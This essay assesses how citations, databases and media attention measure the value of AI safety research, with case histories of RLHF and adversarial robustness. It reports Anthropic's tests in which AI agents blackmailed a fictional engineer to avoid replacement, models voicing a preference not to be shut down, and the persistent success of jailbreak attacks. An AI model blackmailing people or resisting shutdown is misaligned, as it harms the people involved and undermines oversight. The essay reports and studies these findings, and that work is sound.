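They did find that on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, models' accuracy rankings were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that accuracy on BBQ's unambiguous questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capabilities, and had criticised developers for using those questions as a safety metric. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result companies reported for new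 commercial models. A benchmark can evidently stay popular for years after researchers have shown that it measures something else.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. In tests by Wang and colleagues, models with more general knowledge also did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44).

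None of these studies checked whether benchmarks that correlate more strongly with capabilities also get more citations than others of the same age, though this would take little work. If they do, the most cited safety benchmarks would tend to be the ones where developers can raise their scores without doing any safety work.

### Sorting citations by purpose

No published study seems to have sorted the papers that cite safety research into safety work and capabilities work. The data to start one already exist, because the language model that classified papers at the three conferences labelled both kinds. Matching those labels to a citation database would give a first estimate of the split, though only for citations from papers at those conferences.

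A fuller study could take 200 safety papers, spread evenly across topics, years and citation counts, and randomly sample up to 100 papers that cite each one. A sample of 100 would give the share of a safety paper's citing papers that are capabilities research to within about ten percentage points. A language model could do most of the sorting, but people would need to check several hundred of its decisions without knowing which safety paper was cited. The sorting would also need a category for work that aims at both safety and capabilities.

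The main question is whether capabilities research accounts for a larger share of citations to highly cited papers than to rarely cited ones. If the share is about 60% for both, capabilities research inflates all the counts by the same factor and doesn't affect the ranking. If the share is much larger for highly cited papers, excluding those citations could change the ranking a lot. For example, if 80% of one paper's 1,000 citations and 10% of another's 300 come from capabilities work, the first paper has 200 citations from other work and the second has 270.

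Some capabilities-adjacent citations, however, record uses of safety research that could reduce risk, so the study should not discard them all. For example, a company's paper on a more capable model may cite a safety method the company used to train it. The study should therefore also record whether each citing paper only mentions the safety research, reports using it to make a system safer, or reports using it to make a system more capable.

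A count of citations that led to more capable systems would not measure how much sooner the safety research made those systems arrive, since developers might have found the same method themselves a few months later. Estimating the speedup requires a detailed history of the method, including who else was working on it and what developers would have used instead.

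## Two histories: human feedback training and adversarial robustness

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the few safety methods with a history detailed enough for such an estimate, because one of its inventors and several critics have publicly argued about what would have happened without it. Adversarial robustness, the study of AI systems that keep working when someone tries to make them fail, has a huge literature and a more disappointing record. Both fall within the areas that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mapped in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, and both are old enough for us to compare early impressions with later results.

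### From video games to chatbots

RLHF is a way to train a model when nobody can write down exactly what a good answer is. A developer has the model produce pairs of answers and asks people which one in each pair is better. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts people's choices. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

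$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. A lead of one point means that 73% of people should prefer A, and a lead of three points means 95%. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model by trial and error so that its answers get higher scores. The main weakness is that the model learns to give answers that look good to the people judging them, and some of those answers are bad.

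In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which used human feedback to train systems to play video games and control simulated robots. Applying the method to language models took much longer. Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that a prototype from mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. The team hoped to have a full version in the first half of 2018 but didn't complete its first language project until 2019.

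In early 2022, OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model that RLHF had made better at following instructions. ChatGPT followed that November and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. By mid-2023, RLHF was a key part of how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta trained their chatbots. Developers still train models on human preferences, along with feedback from AI models and rewards for answers that a computer can check.

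The InstructGPT paper had about 13,000 citations by 2025. In March 2026, Paper Digest, which counts citations in both papers and patents, ranked the 2017 paper 15th among the roughly 680 papers from NeurIPS 2017 (*Certificate of Recognition*, 2026).

### Did human feedback training reduce risk?

Christiano argues that researchers had to try the simple solution before they could make progress on harder problems. Many of the more ambitious proposals also train a model on judgements that are expensive to collect. In debate, for example, AI systems argue with each other and a person decides who is right. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that training on human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might fail. Some earlier alignment research was necessary only if RLHF needed far too much human feedback to be practical, and trying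 RLHF was a way to find out.

Critics replied that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models. One critic, commenting on the post, argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic also argued that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft and advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have.

Christiano and the critic disagree partly about what developers would have built anyway. Christiano thinks that training ChatGPT to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed earlier progress. The critic doubted that imitation would have worked as well, especially at stopping a chatbot from saying things that embarrass its developer. The critic also pointed out that the only other company with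 its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

Comparisons between two similar OpenAI models come close to testing this. OpenAI trained the first, released in 2022, on highly rated answers without a reward model, and trained the second, released later, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the second was a real but modest improvement. However, the two may also have differed in their underlying training data, and scores on ordinary tasks are weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves when users try to provoke it.

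The other comparison is with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically after its launch in early 2023. The critic took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't commercially viable. But the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was a guess. Another participant noted that Bing repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

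Developers' later behaviour supports each side on a different point. They kept using RLHF when they could have chosen the simpler method, so RLHF was probably commercially valuable. But such a valuable method would soon have attracted other developers, as Christiano predicted.

Christiano guessed that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. The critic also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies that RLHF sped things up by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano did not estimate RLHF's share, but if it was a tenth, the speedup would be one to three days. The two estimates of RLHF's speedup would then differ by a factor of at least 20. On a logarithmic scale, about half of that gap comes from the disagreement about ChatGPT and half from the disagreement about RLHF's share.

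Christiano separately guessed that their own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including some on training language models, sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period. This fits the accompanying estimate of a few days, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. All these numbers are guesses, and it isn't clear how much harm a given speedup does. Christiano suggests that an earlier ChatGPT might have helped by making people pay attention to AI at a time when few were working to reduce the risks.

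Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the original work had no benefits either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters. This seems right, but it means the benefits depend on what safety researchers learned in the time they gained.

Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work did not go well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models, so safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on other approaches in the meantime. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on models about 100 times smaller than the ones they turned out to need.

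Some of the lessons could also have been learned without RLHF. Anthropic found that models trained with it tended to repeat users' opinions and to say they would prefer not to be shut down, but sufficiently large models without RLHF did much the same. Christiano still expects RLHF to make realistic examples of such problems easier to produce, because it lets researchers train models under overseers whom the models can mislead.

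The original work probably had a smaller effect on the arrival of powerful AI than ChatGPT's success suggests, and safety researchers seem to have learned less from it than its inventors hoped. On net, it could have raised or lowered risk. The InstructGPT paper's 13,000 citations don't help much in determining which, because both capabilities and safety researchers cite it.

### What thousands of robustness papers achieved

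Much early research on adversarial robustness concerned image classifiers, programs that recognise objects in images. A small, deliberate change to an image that a person would barely notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers therefore aimed to build robust classifiers, where a classifier $f$ is robust on an image $x$ if $f(x + \delta) = f(x)$ for every change $\delta$ that alters no pixel by more than a fixed amount, often 8/255 (about 3%) of the brightness range.

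Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for testing other people's defences, kept a public list of papers on adversarial robustness. It had more than 1,000 entries in late 2019, according to a reading guide by Carlini (2018), and 13,697 when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A literature this large can produce high citation counts by itself. If a fifth of the papers on the list cite an early paper, that paper has about 2,700 citations even if nobody outside the field has used it.

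Researchers disagree about whether all robustness research counts as safety research. CSET includes it. Riedel and Deibel leave out papers that researchers would probably have written without any concern about transformative AI, and they name adversarial examples as a topic where this rule matters. Their database aimed for near-complete coverage of formal work published by safety organisations from 2016 to 2020, which came to only about 360 works, so the whole robustness literature would have far outnumbered everything else in it.

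Leading researchers in adversarial robustness have been disappointed with its progress for years. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that progress on defences had been slow and that other researchers quickly found errors or gaps in the evaluations of most proposed defences. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), Carlini described spending two months with three colleagues breaking thirteen more. Papers that break a defence also cite it, so failure may have raised some defences' citation counts.

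In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that even the simple image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that the field has moved on to harder ones. With language models, researchers want to prevent "harmful" answers, but nobody has formally defined "harmful". People still find stronger attacks than automated searches do, so defenders can't easily test against the worst case. Researchers often use another AI model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that model can be wrong. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes results hard to reproduce. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress.

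The most convincing reply is that imperfect defences can still reduce risk. Rando and colleagues accept part of this view. They allow that newer models may generally be harder to attack, and say that combining several safeguards has clearly helped protect users. But they distinguish average-case from worst-case security. Most models still produce harmful answers under a good enough attack, and the complicated systems companies now use are hard for outsiders to test.

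How much this distinction matters depends on how persistent the attackers are. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once, assuming attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Chance of success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 10% |

Reducing an attacker's chance of success per attempt from 1% to 0.1% stops about nine tenths of the casual attackers who would have succeeded, but only a little over a third of the persistent ones. Average-case progress therefore helps a lot against casual misuse. Unless companies can also detect and block people who keep trying, it helps less against a determined group, which is probably the bigger concern for the worst harms.

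We also don't know how much of this progress came from the thousands of papers. Some developers train their models on known attacks, as researchers had already done with image classifiers, but companies had strong commercial reasons to build safeguards anyway. Perhaps the most useful lesson from the literature is that developers should distrust any defence that independent experts haven't tried to break. A fairly small number of papers established that lesson, and it would have been much the same if researchers had proposed a tenth as many defences.

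### How often recognition comes late

RLHF took more than five years to go from a paper about games and robots to a mass-market product. Citation researchers have studied similar delays, but they can observe only when a paper becomes highly cited, not when it becomes useful.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, examined 22 million papers from more than a century. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to those in its best year. They then measured how far the actual citations fell below this line:

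$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)},$$

where $c_t$ is the number of citations in year $t$, $\ell_t$ is the height of the line in that year, and $t_m$ is the best year. A paper with steadily rising citations has $B = 0$. One with no citations for ten years and then 50 in the next has $B = 225$, which puts it in the top 1% for delayed recognition.

The scores showed no clear division between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Ke and colleagues conclude that delayed recognition is not exceptional, and that simple models of cumulative advantage produce far less of it than actually occurs. Still, the vast majority of papers had low scores, and for nearly 90% of papers, yearly citations had already fallen sharply from their peak. Neglect alone therefore gives a funder little reason to assume that a paper will be recognized later.

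The most delayed papers were often useful to a different field from their own. Among the 1,000 highest scorers, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. A 1977 anthropology paper about how a small group split up attracted little notice for some 30 years, until network researchers began testing their methods on its data. Practical work can also be slow to get noticed. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) cites earlier findings that more than half of the sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science were application-oriented.

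For most papers, early citations are a reasonable guide to later ones. In *Predicting publication long-term impact through a combination of early citations*, Abramo, D'Angelo and Felici (2019) used early citations and the journal's standing to predict the nine-year citation counts of 123,128 Italian publications. In chemical engineering, these two measures explained about 45% of the variation after one year, 67% after two and 81% after three. Across 170 fields, the average after three years was about 80%, with mathematics the lowest at around 70%. These figures are high partly because the nine-year total includes the early citations. The predictions were also less accurate for papers with few early citations.

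*A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) likewise reports several studies that found short periods adequate. But such periods can work for comparing large groups of papers and still miss many of the most important ones. If log citations follow bell curves and the two-year count explains two thirds of the variation in the final count, only about 40% of the papers that end up in the top 1% will already be there after two years.

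Unusual papers are at a particular disadvantage. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. They report using 1,056,936 articles from 2001, although NBER's summary of the same working paper, *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016), gives 773,311. About 11% of the articles were novel. The most novel 1% in each field had 40% higher odds than non-novel articles of becoming one of the top 1% most cited within 14 years.

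The most novel articles were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their first three years, and more likely from the fourth year on. Moderately novel ones took at least nine years to show any advantage. This is a good reason not to rely on two-year citation counts, but it doesn't mean funders should back every unusual paper. If non-novel articles have a 1% chance of becoming top papers, 40% higher odds would raise that chance to only about 1.4%.

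The delays in both histories also had other causes. RLHF needed much better language models before it could produce a popular chatbot, and more attention to the 2017 paper would not have produced those models immediately. Defences against adversarial inputs got attention quickly, but researchers needed years of failed attempts to learn how hard the problem was.

### What a funder would have concluded after two years

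| Research | Date of a two-year review | What a funder would have seen | What became clear later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 human feedback paper | Mid-2019 | Good results on games and simulated robots, and a late language project | Leading developers adopted the method |
| InstructGPT paper | Early 2024 | A very successful product and rapid adoption | Its effect on risk is still in dispute |
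| First papers on adversarial images, 2013–14 | 2015–16 | A surprising weakness and a precise goal | Even the simple version remains largely unsolved |

A funder reviewing the 2017 paper two years later would probably have seen solid research with no clear route to safer chatbots. Cutting the funding would have been reasonable on that evidence, but the funder would have missed most of the method's later influence. Reviewing InstructGPT, the same funder would have seen enormous influence but might have mistaken commercial success for a reduction in risk.

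In adversarial robustness, early reviews would probably have been too optimistic. The problem was new, easy to measure, important for security and attracting growing interest. Counting citations later would not have corrected this, because the literature kept growing even though the defences still failed.

But a few experts could test a dozen defences in two months, so funders did not have to wait a decade to learn whether a particular one worked. Paying for such tests would have given them better information than citations, and much sooner. RLHF is harder to test this way, because experts can check whether a chatbot behaves better after training but can't rerun the years from 2017 to 2022 without the method.

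## Research that citation databases miss

A paper's citation count can differ between databases, because no database contains every paper or finds every reference. In AI safety, many forum posts and web articles have no meaningful count, nor does any of the research that companies keep private.

### How databases choose works and match references

Web of Science and Scopus, the two main subscription databases, index documents from a preselected list of journals, conferences and books. When an indexed paper cites something outside the list, the databases keep the reference as a secondary entry that users can't search for.

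Google Scholar uses software to search the web for what appear to be scholarly articles. Its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* require a site to consist mainly of papers, technical reports, dissertations or similar work, which seems to rule out most forums. A properly formatted PDF on a researcher's personal website should appear within several weeks. The software finds references by looking for a section with a heading such as "References" in which each entry is a formal citation, so a post that only links to its sources in the text has no reference list for it to read.

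Semantic Scholar, a free service of the Allen Institute for AI, combines data from more than 50 sources, including publishers, arXiv and its own web crawler. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) explains that Semantic Scholar's software extracts the bibliography from each PDF, then compares the title and authors in each entry with the papers in the collection, allowing for small differences.

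OpenAlex, a free database that began in 2022, relies heavily on Crossref, where publishers register their papers and often their reference lists. Borrego and Urbano (2025) point out in *OpenAlex* that the database drops references to works it does not index. If ten papers cite a forum post that has no OpenAlex record, OpenAlex keeps none of those ten citations.

OpenAlex can also split one paper into several records. Borrego and Urbano found a *Nature* article with 3,729 citations under one record and 66,550 under another, while the journal's website showed 3,473. Such errors could easily affect citation counts in AI safety, where the same work may appear as a web article, a preprint and a conference paper.

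### Coverage of computer science and preprints

The best comparison of coverage across fields is somewhat old. *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI* (Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues, 2020) pools the citations that six databases found to highly cited documents from 2006 and calculates the share each database found. The table includes Microsoft Academic, which has since closed, because OpenAlex took over much of its data.

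| Database | Chemistry and materials | Engineering and computer science | Social sciences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Scholar | 90% | 88% | 88% |
| Microsoft Academic | 69% | 63% | 47% |
| Scopus | 75% | 61% | 40% |
| Web of Science | 72% | 48% | 33% |

If a technical paper and a social science paper on AI governance really had the same number of citations, these figures suggest that Web of Science would show about 30% fewer for the governance paper, while Google Scholar would show about the same number for both.

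The comparison covers only documents that all six databases index, so it leaves out works that any of them lacks. *Coverage of highly-cited documents in Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2018) found that Web of Science lacked 11.6% of the highly cited documents in engineering and computer science. Across all fields, Web of Science lacked 8.2% and Scopus lacked 3.4%. The most common reason was that the database had not yet started indexing the journal or conference in 2006.

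Databases differ most in their coverage of preprints. Martín-Martín and colleagues note that Scopus did not cover them, whereas *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) matched 98% of about 3.1 million preprints to OpenAlex records. But a record is only useful for counting citations if it includes the paper's references, and 64% of OpenAlex records have none. That figure overstates the problem, because OpenAlex also has records for millions of items that aren't research, such as library guides.

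*Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (Culbert, Hobert and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison using 16.8 million publications that all three databases contain. OpenAlex had 586 million references for them, and the other two had about 726 million each. The three databases had similar numbers of references to works that they index, so much of the gap comes from references to works outside OpenAlex. For an ordinary published paper, OpenAlex is probably about as good as the subscription databases.

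A larger database won't necessarily make neglected work more visible. De-Moya-Anegón, Sánchez-Jiménez and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Open and Commercial Bibliographic Infrastructures*, report that the extra literature in open databases mostly adds citations to publications that Scopus already covers. They work with SCImago, whose journal rankings use Scopus data, so they may favour Scopus. But the finding is plausible, since obscure papers cite famous ones much more often than famous papers cite obscure ones.

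### Two very different counts of AI safety research

Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus for documents with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 608, with 3,971 citations in total, or about 6.5 each. ETO's set has roughly 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, with an average of 28 citations each, or about 1.26 million in total. It has about 74 times as many articles and 317 times as many citations.

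Part of this difference comes from the choice of database. The 2016 preprint *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has the search phrase in its title and thousands of citations in Google Scholar. It is not among the 20 most cited documents that Azmi and colleagues list, although the 20th has only 46 citations.

We can roughly estimate how much the choice of database matters. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) found that 63% of the works in OpenAlex were not in Scopus, so a broad database might contain about 2.7 times as many documents. Scopus also included only 61% of the known citations in engineering and computer science, so a complete count might be 1.6 times as high. Together, these adjustments would multiply the total by about 4.5, leaving a factor of about 70 unexplained. Even if the database effect were three times as large, a factor of more than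 20 would remain.

Most of the rest probably comes from ETO's broad definition, which includes robustness, explainability and bias, whether or not a paper uses the words "AI safety". Carlini's list of papers on adversarial robustness alone is more than 22 times as long as the list from Scopus. Age also matters, because more than half of the Scopus documents date from 2024 or 2025 and had little time to be cited before the June 2025 search.

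Each definition includes work that the other leaves out. ETO excludes research agendas and is less likely to include public policy research. In the Scopus study, the most cited document, with 104 citations, is a proposal for independent audits of AI systems. The phrase search also returned a review of battery management in aircraft, which ranks 15th. Someone would have to apply the same definition to both databases to separate the two effects properly.

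### Topics that rarely appear at conferences

Even a perfect database of conference papers would give an incomplete picture of AI safety. The language model that found 2,328 safety papers among the 55,794 accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS also sorted them into 17 topics. It put 657 under interpretability and 457 under alignment training. Only nine were on control (preventing an AI system from doing serious damage even if it tries to), five on model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour) and two on AI welfare (whether AI systems have interests that matter morally).

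These counts could be low because few people work on the topics, the work is recent, or it appears elsewhere. Each paper also got only one label, so a paper about a model trained to lie might count under "scheming and deception" (34 papers) instead of "model organisms".

The dataset of 521 safety contributions helps check this, because the annual reviews behind it also covered blog posts. The table compares what share of each dataset falls into three areas, using the 477 scored contributions.

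| Area | Share of conference safety papers | Share of scored contributions in the reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 28% | 22% |
| Control and monitoring | 3% | At least 9% |
| Theory, including agent foundations | 1% | 9% |

The figure for control and monitoring is a minimum. The analysis reports that 8.9% of these contributions needed the most capable models, a percentage that requires at least 45 contributions. The categories don't match exactly, and the people who compiled the reviews may have been especially interested in control and theory. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest that conferences underrepresent both areas. A funder who used conference papers to decide which topics were neglected could overlook much of the existing work on control.

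Many works in the reviews also have no citation data. The analyst could match only 409 of the 521 contributions (79%) to citation counts and treated the other 112 as unknown rather than uncited. About a quarter of the matched contributions qualified as highly cited. If the same were true of the unmatched ones, about 28 more highly cited works would be missing from the list. The real number is probably lower, since posts are harder to match and seem less likely to attract formal citations.

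### Forum posts, web articles and unpublished work

Researchers have good reasons to post their work on forums rather than submit it to conferences. They can publish a post the day they finish it and get objections within hours, while conference review takes months. Posts also suit preliminary ideas, small experiments and negative results, which reviewers might reject as not new enough. If the people most likely to use a result already read the forum, a conference paper may do little to help them find it.

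AI companies often publish research on their own websites, where they can choose the date, length and format. They also leave some research unpublished because publishing it would help competitors, reveal a weakness to attackers or take too much time. ETO's figures omit non-public research, and nobody outside the companies can say how much there is.

Forum authors usually cite each other with links, which citation databases mostly don't count. A conference paper may list a forum post in its references, but whether that adds to the post's citation count depends on the database. Scopus would keep the reference as a secondary entry, while OpenAlex would drop it unless the post had a record there.

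Having no recorded citations is therefore much weaker evidence of unimportance for a post than for a conference paper. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of posts and 10% of conference papers are important. If 5% of the important papers and 40% of the others have no citations after three years, learning that a paper has none lowers the chance that it is important from 10% to 1.4%. If 90% of the important posts and 98% of the others have no recorded citations, learning that a post has none lowers the chance only to 9.3%. The conclusion holds whenever important and unimportant posts are almost equally likely to have no recorded citations.

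A citation count of zero is not evidence about the value of unpublished research, because outsiders can't cite what they haven't seen. Such research can reduce risk unusually directly. For example, an employee who finds a flaw in a model before release can tell the people able to fix it, without needing any outside attention. But plenty of internal research presumably changes nothing.

Leaving work out of a database also makes the most cited papers look more important than they are. Suppose the most cited 1% of papers in a database account for 60% of the risk reduction from all the works in it. If 30% of the field's risk reduction comes from work outside the database, those papers account for only 42% of the field's total. Risk reduction could still be concentrated in a few works, but some of those works would have no citation count.

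### Do important ideas become papers anyway?

One could argue that these omissions matter little because researchers eventually write up their important ideas as papers. A forum post would then be a kind of draft, and the databases would miss its ideas only until the paper came out.

Anthropic's study of whether AI agents would blackmail people in fictional scenarios fits this pattern. The company published it as a web article in June 2025 and posted a preprint in October. By August 2026 the study had 156 citations, or about 130 a year since the web article. That rate is nearly three times the cut-off for highly cited work in the dataset of 521 contributions. A funder who relied on citations would have missed the study for a few months at most.

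But this was an easy case, because a large company had the staff to prepare a preprint and the publicity to make people look for it. The preprint also kept the article's title, so software that compares titles and authors could match references to either version. An independent researcher with a promising post may have no time to turn it into a paper, and may not need to if the right people have already read it.

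The example also came from a list of works with citation counts, so it can't be used to estimate how often important ideas never become papers. A fair test would start with posts that experts considered important when they appeared, then check how many had led to papers three years later. The 112 unmatched contributions are a possible starting point, since the compilers of the annual reviews thought them worth including. Some are probably too recent to have become papers, and others may have become papers under different titles.

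Even when an idea becomes a paper, someone else may get the credit. If one researcher proposes a safety test in a post and another team develops it into a well-cited paper, the citation count reflects the idea's spread, but the person who proposed it may have no citations. This matters more to a funder choosing between people than to one choosing between topics. A funder choosing between people would need to read the paper's acknowledgements and ask its authors where the idea came from.

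## News and social media attention to AI safety results

News coverage can include research that citation databases miss. Anthropic's blackmail study, for example, was in the news months before there was a preprint to cite. Attention metrics could therefore fill some of the gaps in citation counts, but only if journalists and social media users tend to choose the research that does most to reduce risk.

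### What makes a result newsworthy

The journalism researchers Harcup and O'Neill read 711 lead stories from ten British newspapers in November 2014 and recorded which newsworthy qualities each had. Bad news was the most common, at 62% of the stories, followed by surprise at 49% and entertainment at 47%. Only 19% contained good news. Among 25 of that year's most shared stories on Facebook and Twitter, entertainment and surprise were slightly more common than bad news. The researchers added conflict, drama and "shareability" to their list of what makes news, and included large corporations among the powerful institutions that attract coverage.

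Harcup and O'Neill saw only published stories, not the ones editors had rejected, so we can't tell from these shares how much being bad news improves a story's chances of being published.

AI safety results differ a lot in how newsworthy they are. "A chatbot blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down" has a threat, a conflict, a surprise and usually a famous company, and anyone can follow it. A new monitoring method that caught 97% of an AI agent's sabotage attempts, up from 91% with the old method, would cut undetected attempts by two thirds. That result may matter more for safety, but it is less newsworthy because it is good news and takes the form of a change in a percentage.

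### What coverage of medical research selects

*Media Coverage of Medical Journals* (Selvaraj, Borkar and Prasad, 2014) examined whether newspapers pick out better medical research. It compared 75 studies covered by large American newspapers with 75 from five leading medical journals. Randomised trials made up 17% of the covered studies and 35% of the journal studies. Among observational studies, the median number of participants was 1,984 for those covered by newspapers and 21,136 for those from the journals.

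This doesn't necessarily mean that journalists prefer weak designs, since many of the covered studies came from less prestigious journals, which may publish fewer trials. Wang, Bolland and colleagues (2015), in *Media Coverage, Journal Press Releases and Editorials*, looked only at seven leading journals. Major newspapers covered 38% of the observational studies and 34% of the randomised trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Taking the two studies together, I think newspapers mostly ignore how strong a design is. The journals' own publicity may partly explain this, since they issued press releases for 49% of the observational studies and 18% of the trials.

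Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, checked whether findings covered by newspapers held up. They started with 4,723 studies linking diseases to genes, habits and other possible causes, 156 of which newspapers had covered. They counted a finding as holding up if a meta-analysis, which pools the studies on a question, agreed with it and the original effect was no more than twice the pooled effect. Of the covered findings, 48.7% held up, including 34% of those from the first study on a question and 56% of those from later studies. Newspapers were more than five times as likely to cover a first study as a later one.

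Dumas-Mallet and colleagues attribute much of the poor record of covered findings to newspapers' preference for new ones, which seems overstated. If newspapers had covered first and later studies in proportion to their numbers, and each kind had held up at the rate it did, about 54% of covered findings would have held up. The study also didn't compare covered findings with ones that newspapers ignored, so it can't show that covered research is less reliable than research that isn't covered.

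Newspapers ran 234 articles on 35 initial studies whose findings later failed to hold up, but only four articles reported a failure. All four concerned a 2003 study linking a gene to depression, which newspapers had covered in 50 articles. Newspapers also covered none of the 174 initial studies that found no effect. They might likewise ignore an AI safety team that tests for a danger and doesn't find it.

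*Dynamics of Cross-Platform Attention to Retracted Papers* (Peng, Romero and Horvát, 2021) compared 3,851 papers that were later retracted with similar papers from the same journals. In the first six months after publication, the later-retracted papers got more mentions on social media, on blogs and in the news, including in outlets with high-quality science reporting. On Twitter, they still got more mentions after the researchers excluded critical tweets.

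Surprising claims may be both more newsworthy and more often wrong. But attention may also expose errors, since people are more likely to find flaws in a widely read paper. In that case, popular papers would be overrepresented among retractions even if they were no worse than others.

Retractions mostly come too late to limit attention, since about 94% of the papers got no mentions in the month before their retraction. *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric* examined 168 popular retracted articles and found that 156 got more attention than their retraction notices, while 12 got less. Some of this gap is inevitable because the articles were chosen for being popular. Prominence can also help with correction, as *Retraction Models and Data* (2026) found that highly cited papers see larger drops in citations after a retraction.

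### From a fictional company to the headlines

The blackmail story began in May 2025 with the system card for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. In a test described in the card, the model worked at a fictional company and could read its emails. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model usually attempted blackmail. *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025) explains that the testers had prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions and left it only two real options, blackmail or accepting replacement.

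A month later, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which put 16 models from several developers through similar tests. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The article calls 79% the lowest rate, but that seems to apply only to the models it lists. Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail* gives rates of 12% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 9% for OpenAI's o3 and 1% for its o4-mini in adapted versions of the test. These versions aren't directly comparable with the original, but including their results extends the low end of the range from 79% to 1%, which gives a very different impression.

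Headlines kept the blackmail, the threat of shutdown and the largest number. They mostly dropped the restricted choices, and some coverage changed the result:

- Harvey (2025), in *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be*, turned behaviour in a contrived test into a general rule.
- Çelebi (2025), in *Anthropic finds*, reported that 96% of top models chose blackmail. This confuses how often one model did it with how many models did it, and 96% of 16 models would be 15.4 models.
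- Urbain (2025), in *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators*, had a headline that mentioned stress-testing, but the story opened as though Claude had blackmailed a real engineer.

People who read past the headlines could often find the caveats. For example, Nolan's June article quotes Anthropic explaining that it had forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm" and that models usually have more options in real deployments.

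The 96% figure alone isn't enough to estimate risk. The chance that an agent blackmails someone in ordinary use is the chance that it encounters a situation like the one tested, multiplied by the chance that it then resorts to blackmail. The study measured only the second. If one working session in ten million created such a situation, a 96% rate would produce about one blackmail attempt per ten million sessions. The study was still worth doing because it showed that models from several developers would resort to blackmail under pressure, but the headline figure was the result that depended most on how Anthropic had designed the test.

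### What Anthropic did next

In 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 had achieved a perfect score on the test, never resorting to blackmail. Training a model on good responses to situations very like the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but adding reasoning about values and ethics to those responses reduced it to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well on the test and better on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour.

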